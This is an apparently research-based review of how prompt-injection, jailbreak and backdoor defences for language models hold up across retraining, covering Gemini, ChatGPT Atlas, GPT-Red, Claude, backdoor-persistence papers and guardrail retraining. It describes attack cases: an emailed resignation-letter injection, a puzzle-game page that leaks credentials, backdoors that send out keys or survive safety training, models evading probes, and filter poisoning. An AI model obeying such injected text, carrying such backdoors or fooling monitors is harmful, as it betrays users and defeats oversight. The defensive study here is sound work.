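Shi and colleagues improved Gemini 2.5's weakest result with a much simpler measure. Adding a warning to the model's prompt cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. With a warning, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%.

Most of the protection here seems to have come from the warning, since the older model did nearly as well with it despite having no adversarial training. Retraining still cut the attack success rate from 10.8% to 6.2%, a reduction of about 43%, which is worthwhile for a service that reads millions of emails. But in this scenario, an operator using the new model without the warning would have been far worse off than one using the old model with it.

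An operator can change a prompt in minutes and reverse the change just as quickly, whereas a new model needs training and testing. It makes sense to use the prompt for an immediate response and the next checkpoint for a more lasting one, provided the operator tests them together, because a warning that works well on one model might work badly on its replacement.

An attacker can adapt to a warning, just as to a model, by running the search with the warning in place. Dent lost most of its advantage when tested this way. An operator who relies on a warning should therefore run the same search with the exact wording in use, and repeat it whenever the wording or the model changes.

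Google doesn't rely on the model alone in its products. Its post on mitigating prompt injection lists additional defences for Gemini, including separate classifiers that look for injections, "security thought reinforcement", removing suspicious web addresses and asking the user for confirmation. In the test scenario, a confirmation request such as "Send this email to an unknown address?" could stop the attack even after the model had followed the injected instructions, if the user read it. The 94.6% therefore isn't an estimate of how often such an attack would succeed against Gmail.

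### Later Gemini models

On its security blog for Workspace, its suite of office software, Google describes a continuing cycle of finding new attacks and updating its defences, and says that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and then move on. OpenAI uses a similar cycle for its browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas.

Comparable figures for newer Gemini models are hard to find. The Gemini 3 model card describes the model as Google's most secure yet and mentions "increased resistance to prompt injections", but according to VentureBeat, it gives improvements relative to earlier models and no absolute success rates. Such improvements are hard to interpret without a starting point, because an attack that succeeds half as often could have gone from 90% to 45% or from 2% to 1%.

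Figures from different developers are often hard to compare because they come from different kinds of test. A VentureBeat article on Anthropic's browser agent compares two published numbers. One is a robustness score of 0.963, which measures resistance to known attacks in one setting. The other is Anthropic's attack success rate of 31.5%, from 129 browser environments in which the attacker adapted to the model's behaviour. The first test is more like the one behind Gemini 2.5's 18%, and the second is more like the one behind its 42%. So even if a score of 0.963 means that 3.7% of attacks succeed, the two numbers don't show that the first system is more than eight times as safe.

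Google announced its next generation, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The adversarial robustness chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks, with separate parts on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm, so its results can't be added to the series for 2.0 and 2.5. Extending that series would require running the original email and calendar tests on each new model, using both the saved injections and fresh searches for new ones.

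## ChatGPT Atlas and retraining on newly found attacks

Google added its training against prompt injection to a new generation of Gemini. OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT Atlas, a product people were already using, with one that had similar training. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a model reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI launched it in October 2025, and security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

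OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes a security update to the agent, prompted by a new class of injections that OpenAI's automated search had found. The company gave all Atlas users a new adversarially trained checkpoint and strengthened the safeguards around it.

### From a new attack to a new checkpoint

The attacker in this search is a language model that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning. It tries many attacks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had found the draft on a page or in an email. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and every action it took. The attacker uses this to revise the injection and test it again, often several times, before submitting a final version.

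The reasoning is much more useful to the attacker than a plain pass or fail. For example, it might show that the agent noticed the instruction but ignored it because the sender was a stranger. The attacker could then write the next draft to look like it came from a colleague.

OpenAI then trains updated agents against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. It repeats this repair each time the search finds something new. The attacks can also reveal weaknesses in monitoring or in the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. The process can include techniques that OpenAI sees real attackers use.

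In OpenAI's example, the attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent to email a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the attacker's email, treats its instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI advises users to check the confirmation requests that its agents should make before sending an email, but doesn't say whether the agent made one here.

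### Finding attacks before outsiders do

OpenAI claims three advantages over outside attackers: it can read the agent's hidden reasoning, it knows how its own defences work, and it has a lot of computing power. It also has the intermediate checkpoints from training, which Yang and colleagues found very useful for attacking a finished model.

The training method itself is no longer an advantage. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an attacker that outside researchers trained by reinforcement learning, with a budget of 260 trials for each pair of user task and attacker goal.

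The loop stays ahead only if OpenAI's search finds the attacks that outsiders would find, early enough for OpenAI to release a fix. OpenAI reports that its attacker discovered strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. This shows that the search goes beyond known attacks, but it doesn't show that outsiders seldom find attacks the search has missed, which the loop depends on.

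Outsiders found at least one attack on Atlas around this time. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX got Atlas and other AI browsers to bypass their guardrails. The attack used a web page disguised as a puzzle game that rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once an agent accepted the game's rules, the page could lead it to reveal the user's login details. 文少 (2026) writes in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* that LayerX reported the attack to the makers of six products between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and LayerX found that Anthropic's patch didn't solve the problem.

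A simple model shows how much the timing matters. Suppose outsiders take A days on average to find a particular attack, OpenAI takes B days, and training and releasing a fix takes another L days. If each side is equally likely to succeed on any given day, the chance that the fix arrives before outsiders find the attack is

A / (A + B) × e^(−L/A)

The figures below are invented, since OpenAI publishes none of these times.

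| Outsiders' search (A) | OpenAI's search (B) | Time to release a fix (L) | Chance the fix comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10 days | 30 days | 67% |
| 100 days | 1 day | 30 days | 73% |
| 100 days | 10 days | 7 days | 85% |

In this example, releasing fixes in a week instead of a month helps more than searching ten times as fast. Even with a 67% chance of fixing each attack in time, the chance of fixing five independent attacks in time is only 14%. An attack that the internal search can't find stays unfixed until someone reports it or uses it.

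OpenAI's December post doesn't report attack success rates before or after the update, the time from discovery to release, or any systematic re-test of old attacks. At least one attack was replayed, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Prompt Injection Is a Lasting Threat to AI Browsers* notes that the updated agent detected the injection in the resignation demo and flagged it to the user. One blocked email isn't enough to calculate a carry-over rate. Google, by contrast, published results for both old and new attacks on Gemini.

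### Why the problem may be permanent

OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. It hopes that repeatedly finding and fixing weaknesses will make attacks harder and more expensive.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published a similar view two weeks earlier in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat user input only as data. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence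 of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

On this view, adversarial training makes a successful attack less likely but can't supply the missing boundary. The NCSC post recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. For instance, a model processing text from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger would. An agent with these limits couldn't send a resignation letter while reading the inbox, even if an email contained instructions to do so. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

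OpenAI has since put more emphasis on limits of this kind. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One 2025 attack reported by outside researchers looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI says that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss such attacks. ChatGPT therefore also checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it asks the user or blocks the transfer.

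In June, OpenAI added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT that turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). This protects users more firmly than a new checkpoint can, but they lose those features.

### GPT-Red and later OpenAI models

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of the loop. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, using about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. It rewarded defenders for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so they gained little by refusing everything. It used a varied group of defenders because an attacker that faced only one often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

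OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. In one test, OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and evaluated it on the stronger half, which is harder than testing on a random half. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the best group.

OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the accompanying post, *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares several model versions on known prompt injections in connected services such as email, and in search results and other tool outputs. The table shows the card's scores converted to attack success rates.

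| Known attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 35.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Search and tools | 57.7% | 43.2% | 30.3% | 9.0% |

Resistance to new attacks has also improved. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that when GPT-Red wrote new indirect injections for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, 3.77% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports 99.79% resistance, or a 0.21% success rate for attacks.

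These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 44%. The true figure could be well below that because some situations are easier to exploit than others.

The security company Gray Swan measured repeated attempts directly, using 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement, compared with eighteenfold against GPT-Red. The two tests count success differently, so the gap is hard to interpret, but one possible explanation is that training against GPT-Red protects a model best against GPT-Red.

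The GPT-Red work also provides some evidence about whether developers can find attacks before outsiders do. In a copy of a public contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. They replayed the contest's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6 and, after correcting a grading error, counted no successes.

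An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that disguises an injection as the agent's own reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. But an outside team found it independently at about the same time, so OpenAI's lead can't have been long.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also mentions regression testing against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But none of these results are for Atlas as a product. GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that involve images, which matters for an agent that works from screenshots.

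### Tests by outside researchers

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. It first tried each injection as written, then let an attacker revise it in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts in total.

| Model | Original injection | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

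Of the seven models, GPT-5.5 was the least vulnerable to the original injections, but the attacker eventually succeeded on nearly two-thirds of GPT-5.5's tasks. OpenAI had already trained the model with GPT-Red's predecessors. Attacks that tried to make it change something in an application, as in the resignation example, succeeded 28.52% of the time, compared with 81.43% for attacks that only tried to alter its answer. The benchmark's results don't cover GPT-5.6 or Astra, so they can't be used to check the gains OpenAI reports for those models.

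The same kind of agent can look safe when the attacker gets fewer tries. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for a simple automated attacker limited to five queries per combination of task and attack template. The paper warns against concluding that stronger attackers would also fail.

### Anthropic and academic work

Wallace and colleagues say that Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to reward models for resisting malicious inputs. Anthropic has published more detailed figures than most companies on how often attacks succeed as attempts are repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections against that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reports that an attacker using a graphical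 interface against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

The 31.5% success rate against Anthropic's browser agent was for Opus 4.8. For its successor, Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. The browser comparison may exaggerate the model's improvement, because the 31.5% was measured without safeguards and the zero may have been measured with them. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The figures also don't separate the effect of retraining on newly found attacks from that of a more capable model.

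*AdvSim2Real* (2026) helps show why that separation matters. It trains a small web agent in a simulated web, first on ordinary tasks and then against an attacker that adapts. The first stage, which included no training on injections, raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 48.1% to 54.3%. Its completion rate without attacks also rose, from 74.9% to 79.3%, so at least some of the improvement under attack probably came from greater general ability.

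In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an agent this way had failed. Willison (2026) thinks developers' training makes these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

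## Retraining that leaves backdoors in place or undoes earlier fixes

OpenAI's loop fixes vulnerabilities to the attacks its own search finds. But developers usually build a new checkpoint from an old one's parameters or training data, so the new checkpoint can keep a flaw that nobody has found. The new training can also weaken a fix that worked in the previous version.

### A backdoor that ordinary retraining does not remove

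Backdoors are hard to repair because the developer doesn't know the trigger and so may have no example to train on. A user's report may provide one, but *Patcher* (2026), which proposes a repair method for backdoored language models, points out that correcting the reported prompt can leave the trigger working in other contexts.

The best-known early evidence that retraining can leave a backdoor in place is the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to insert security flaws into code when a trigger was present, and the backdoor stayed active after safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

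In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) retested a public reproduction of the Sleeper Agents backdoor in the open model Mistral 7B. Retraining on clean examples barely affected the backdoor, lowering the attack's success rate from 93.2% to 92.0%, but two newer defences cut the rate to zero.

Zhang and colleagues then built a backdoor meant to survive all of these defences. They used 193 training examples to plant it in eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When a prompt contains the trigger, the model answers harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after they retrained each model on clean data. The standard defence used 300 clean examples.

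| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.6% | 91.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.7% | at least 95.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| GLM-4 32B | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

The same retraining worked well against older backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, cutting the success rate of a conventional one from 95.2% to zero and that of another from 97.1% to 14.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the older backdoors conflict more sharply with what safety training teaches, so retraining has more to correct. They present this as a pattern in their measurements, not a proven cause.

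Six other defences failed on Llama 3.1 8B. Two retrain the model to stay safe when its internal activity shifts as a trigger would shift it. The others prune the least important parameters, store the parameters at lower precision, add randomness to word choice, or try to detect prompts that contain a trigger. The backdoor still worked more than 96% of the time after each of the first five. The detector, set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, caught none of the prompts with a trigger.

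Routine testing would probably have missed the backdoor too. In the three models where Zhang and colleagues measured side effects, the models gave harmful answers to harmful prompts without the trigger at most 1.4% of the time, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by at most about one point.

Heavier retraining and pruning did remove the backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B, but they also damaged the model.

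| Defence | Backdoor success | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| Retraining, 3 passes through the data | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| Retraining, 5 passes | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| Retraining, 7 passes | 4.3% | 38.1% |
| Pruning 20% of parameters | 100% | 41.4% |
| Pruning 40% | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| Pruning 50% | 0.9% | 21.8% |

Some of the damage from retraining may come from repeating the same 300 examples so many times. More varied data might remove the backdoor with less damage, but the experiment doesn't test this. A real defender also wouldn't have the trigger, so they couldn't measure the values in the table's middle column or tell whether five passes were enough or seven were needed.

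### How a new checkpoint inherits the flaw

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters and adjusts them to fit the new examples. Harmless examples almost never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly penalise the hidden behaviour, though the backdoor may fade as a side effect of the parameter changes. A developer who makes a new checkpoint every month from the same compromised base starts each one with the same backdoor.

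Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how much a backdoor fades during later training. They planted one in each of three open coding models. When a model read a certain comment in a program, it ran a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on 5,000 records of successfully completed coding tasks and then by reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks.

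The first stage cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a variant where the trigger appeared early in the task, the rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with 100 test prompts the increase could be due to chance.

An attacker can also prepare for the developer's training. When Zhan and colleagues adjusted the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model in advance to make the backdoor last, the backdoor still worked 74% of the time after the first stage of training and 76% after the second. The backdoor was less well hidden in the largest model. The clean version solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard coding benchmark and the backdoored version only 6.7%, so a developer who compared them would have noticed something was wrong.

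Other experiments found more persistent backdoors. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a backdoor kept working more than 90% of the time in one test environment and 100% in another after further training on thousands of clean examples. But only 70 of the clean examples in the first environment came from the airline tasks used in the test, regardless of the dataset's size. Zhan and colleagues used thousands of relevant examples, which may be why their training removed more. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. It still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's sorting accuracy was nearly identical to a clean model's, so the developer's usual accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

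Pretraining a new base model avoids inheriting the old parameters, but the flaw may be in the data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), malicious text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The backdoor persisted through three later stages of training and worked more often in larger models. Pretraining again on the same data would presumably recreate it. An operator who doesn't know the source of a backdoor would need a base model with different parameters and different data to escape it, and would have to trust whoever supplied them.

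### Safety training that harmless fine-tuning removes

Retraining can also undo a repair, as may have happened when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lost much of its resistance to jailbreaks between two releases. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) contains a controlled example. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to estimate some property of the model, such as whether it is about to give harmful help. The researchers took a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal behaviour had been removed and trained it to produce activity that the probes classed as harmless.

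When the researchers left the probes unchanged, the model learned to get past them while still giving harmful answers. When they refitted the probes after every step, the answers became safer. The model rarely refused outright but often reinterpreted the request. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one version gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish.

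The researchers then fine-tuned this model and the original Llama 3 8B Instruct on 400 harmless conversations and scored their answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). The table compares the original with the version trained against 16 constantly refitted probes. It also includes tests in which an attacker writes the first words of the answer or removes refusal again. The scores come from two versions of the same judge, so small differences mean little.

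| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Probe-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Attacker writes the first words of the answer | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Attacker strips out refusal | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless conversations | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning with 20% harmful conversations | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Before fine-tuning, the probe-trained model looked at least as safe as the original on every test. Harmless fine-tuning then returned it to about 0.76, the stripped model's score before probe training. The other three probe-trained versions also lost their safety. So how well a fix resists attacks at release is a poor predictor of how long it will last.

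The paper's explanation, which it calls untested, is that the probe training made only a small change to a model that otherwise complied with harmful requests, and that further training may easily override a small change. Llama 3 8B Instruct, by contrast, still had all of its safety training from Meta. This difference means the results don't show that training against probes is inherently less durable than teaching refusals. Showing that would require starting both methods from the same unsafe model, making changes of similar size, and fine-tuning the results on the same data.

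The original model's durability was also limited. When 80 of the 400 conversations were harmful, its score rose to 0.86, higher than the probe-trained model's. Even harmless data can do some damage. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five safety-trained models on everyday tasks, such as sorting news stories and judging whether film reviews were positive, and the average success rate of harmful requests rose by 7.7 percentage points. For Llama 3 8B, the effect depended on the task. The success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 41% to 49% after training on film reviews, but fell to 36% after training on yes-or-no reading questions.

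### Keeping old attacks for testing and training

The simplest precaution is to save every attack that has worked and try it on each new checkpoint, as software developers do with old bugs in regression testing. *PatchBench* (2026) shows what a useful test case looks like. It pairs a prompt with a harmful answer that a particular model gave, and leaves out vague or borderline answers because a tester couldn't tell whether a repair had removed them. It also uses each prompt as a starting point for checking that the repair hasn't damaged the model's behaviour on related prompts. After repairing a prompt about making a poison, for example, a developer might check that the model still explains which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

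Replaying each attack once isn't enough, because the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. On Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the early trigger still worked on 2 of 100 prompts after all the training. If an attack works 2% of the time, 20 replays have a 67% chance of missing it, and it takes about 150 to have a 95% chance of catching it. Even a long series of replays can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the collection.

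A developer can also put old attacks back into the training data, so that each run minimises

loss on new data + λ × loss on old attacks paired with correct responses

where λ sets how much the old attacks count. Without the second term, nothing in the training stops the model from drifting away from the repair. The harmless conversations in the probe experiment had no such term, and adding a few refusals would have been a useful comparison. The developer should also keep some attacks out of the training data for testing, as Google did with some of its tools.

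This method requires continued access to the attacks and enough computing power to repeat the training. Wang and colleagues argue that repeating safety training for every updated checkpoint is costly and may interfere with what the model has learned about its task.

### Moving a fix from one checkpoint to another

A cheaper idea is to save the change that the safety training made to the parameters and add it to the next model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) does this with simple arithmetic:

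new fine-tuned model = new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

If fine-tuning raised a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53 in the old model, and the same parameter is 0.48 in the new base model, transferring the change gives 0.51. The paper reports transferring the changes from instruction training between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, in both directions. Without further training, the resulting models often performed about as well as Meta's own fine-tuned versions. The reported gains are in following instructions and doing tasks, though, and a model can keep those gains and still lose an earlier repair.

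The subtraction also requires both models to have their parameters arranged the same way. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes a method for moving fine-tuning between releases without new training or data. If the releases have different numbers of layers, it suggests removing layers from the larger or repeating the last block of the smaller. It warns that developers need to keep checking updated models for errors.

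SafeGene measures safety directly. Wang and colleagues made a less safe copy of each of their five models and trained a small add-on that made the copy behave like the safe original again. They kept only the parts of the add-on in the layers that responded most to harmful requests. They then attached those parts to four versions of the model, each fine-tuned for a different task, and adjusted only one number per layer using a few examples.

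The add-on cut the average success rate of harmful requests by 11.5 percentage points, more than the 7.7-point rise caused by fine-tuning. Accuracy on the tasks barely changed. The benefit ranged from 3 to 8 points for Llama 3 8B and from 17 to 26 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The add-on always came from the same base model as the checkpoint it protected. SafeGene therefore supports reusing a fix across an operator's own fine-tuned versions, but it doesn't test what happens when the supplier releases a new base.

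*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) uses a small add-on to give an existing model the safety behaviour of an improved one. On 100 harmful requests, three kinds of jailbreak succeeded every time without the add-on and never with it. An attacker who knew about the add-on might do better.

An operator who wants to carry a safety fix to a new base model would have to combine these tests. They could transfer the parameter change, then run both saved and newly developed attacks on the new base with and without it. They should also know where the change came from, because a backdoor planted during the old fine-tuning would be part of it and might transfer too.

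### Updates that provably keep a property

None of these methods guarantees that the next update will leave a fix intact. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) offers a limited guarantee. Before any update, the developer calculates a region of parameter values within which the model is certain to keep a chosen level of accuracy on its old task. The developer can then train on any data, by any method, as long as the final parameters stay inside the region.

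In practice the region is a box that gives every parameter a lower and an upper limit. If the limits for one parameter are 0.35 and 0.48 and training moves it to 0.55, the developer sets it back to 0.48. To check a box, the method calculates the lowest and highest output that any parameters inside it could produce for each test example, and assumes the worst combination. An optimiser then searches for the largest box that still meets the accuracy requirement, because a larger box lets later training change the parameters more.

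The guarantee has to allow for the limited number of test examples. One version of the correction requires the worst-case accuracy on N held-out examples to exceed the promised accuracy by

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so promising 90% accuracy requires a worst case of at least 93.9% on the sample.

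Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small networks. A classifier with two convolutional layers learned the MNIST digits two at a time. For CIFAR-10 and hate-speech detection, they left a large pretrained model unchanged and updated only a small classifier on top of it. The hate-speech classifiers learned new datasets, sometimes slightly less well than without limits, but kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the first. On two MNIST tasks, the whole process took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

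The worst-case calculation becomes more pessimistic with every layer, so in larger networks the limits on the early layers can become so tight that those layers effectively stop learning. A box can also give the wrong parameters room to move. In one digit experiment, the model reached only 20% accuracy on its second task, but 73% when the researchers used a sample of that task's data to decide which parameters needed room. A developer preparing for future attacks seldom has such a sample.

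The guarantee in the experiments covers accuracy on an old task, not resistance to attack. In principle, a developer could require the model to keep refusing a collection of old jailbreaks. The guarantee would then cover prompts drawn from the same source as that collection, but an adaptive attacker looks for prompts that are unlike it. It also wouldn't remove a backdoor, because the box is built around the old parameters and the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour that nobody thought to test.

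An operator who keeps a new checkpoint's parameters close to the old ones to protect an earlier repair is also likely to keep more of the old model's undiscovered weaknesses, so attacks that exploit them are more likely to work on the new checkpoint. Chang and colleagues found that most reliable jailbreaks already carry over between models that share a pretraining run.

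## Retraining a small filter instead of the main model

Every update to a main model can undo an earlier fix or preserve an old flaw. An operator can leave that model alone and replace the guardrail in front of it. A guardrail is small enough to retrain in hours, and a bad version can't damage the main model's other abilities. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that the safety training of deployed models often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks, because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. They tested whether a separate jailbreak detector could keep up if retrained weekly.

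### A detector that labels its own training data

Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary chatbot prompts from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and similar sites. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 using data from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the jailbreaks that worked. They estimated from archived copies which prompts were popular or rising each day, drew ten a day, and attached a different harmful request to each.

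The detector is a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The researchers first trained it on prompts from the first month, with correct labels. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training set as if the labels were correct. They then trained the next week's detector on everything collected so far.

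A detector trained only on the first month missed about 4% of later jailbreaks when set to flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts. Retraining it weekly on its own labels cut the miss rate to 0.3%, the same as retraining it on correct labels.

The detector can improve by training on its own labels here because the jailbreaks changed gradually. A new prompt that reuses most of a familiar role-play looks enough like the old ones for the detector to label it correctly. Training on that prompt then teaches the detector the new wording, which helps it label the next variation. The data probably make this easier than it would be in practice, because the 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 74 templates, and many templates must recur from week to week.

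When the detector misses an attack, the same process makes things worse, because the attack enters the training set labelled as harmless and the next detector learns to let it through. Self-labelling reduced detection slightly when the researchers started with one week of correct labels instead of a month. At a 1% false alarm rate, the retrained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector they never retrained.

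Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison a self-updating filter's training data so that the filter blocks harmless prompts or misses attacks.

### Attacks unlike the old ones

Piet and colleagues also tested the detector on two automated attacks absent from their data, GCG and AutoDAN. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the main model, it caught only 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN.

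A second system, active monitoring, is meant for such cases. When the main model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with each of ten others. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a general-purpose jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 79% of the effective GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. Because it works only after the main model has answered and has a false alarm rate of about 1%, it is best used to show analysts new attacks that they can label for the detector.

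Piet and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks on either system, so the 0.3% applies only to jailbreaks that people share publicly.

An operator who has seen a new attack can also train the filter on it directly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write up to 1,000 variations for each attack strategy and fine-tuned a filter on them. With one observed example per strategy, this cut the success rate more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for variants the filter had not seen. For example, they tested the filter on requests in Morse code after training it on requests in a Caesar cipher. The average success rate across further attacks and unseen variants was 12% without the generated variations and about 1.3% with all of them. Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants in advance, so this isn't a test of adaptive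 attacks.

### A guardrail in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Sangfor uses a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail to screen conversations with its customers' AI systems.

A round starts when Sangfor's security team confirms that the guardrail is misjudging some kind of traffic. The problem may be a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, such as a request for explosives written in classical Chinese, or a harmful subject missing from the guardrail's training, such as help with gambling. The team writes a description and supplies at least 30 examples. The rest is mostly automatic:

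1. **Generating examples.** Language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful. For a new disguise, they work out its rules and apply them to plain requests, both harmful and harmless. For a new subject, the harmless examples cover the same subject, so that the guardrail can't just block every mention of gambling.
2. **Checking and rebalancing.** The system checks the labels, then has the current guardrail classify each example eight times. It keeps every example that the guardrail ever gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.
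3. **Training.** The system trains a fresh copy of the base model on the examples kept from this round and all earlier ones.
4. **Choosing the next step.** The system scores the new version and either deploys it, gives it further training or generates new examples.

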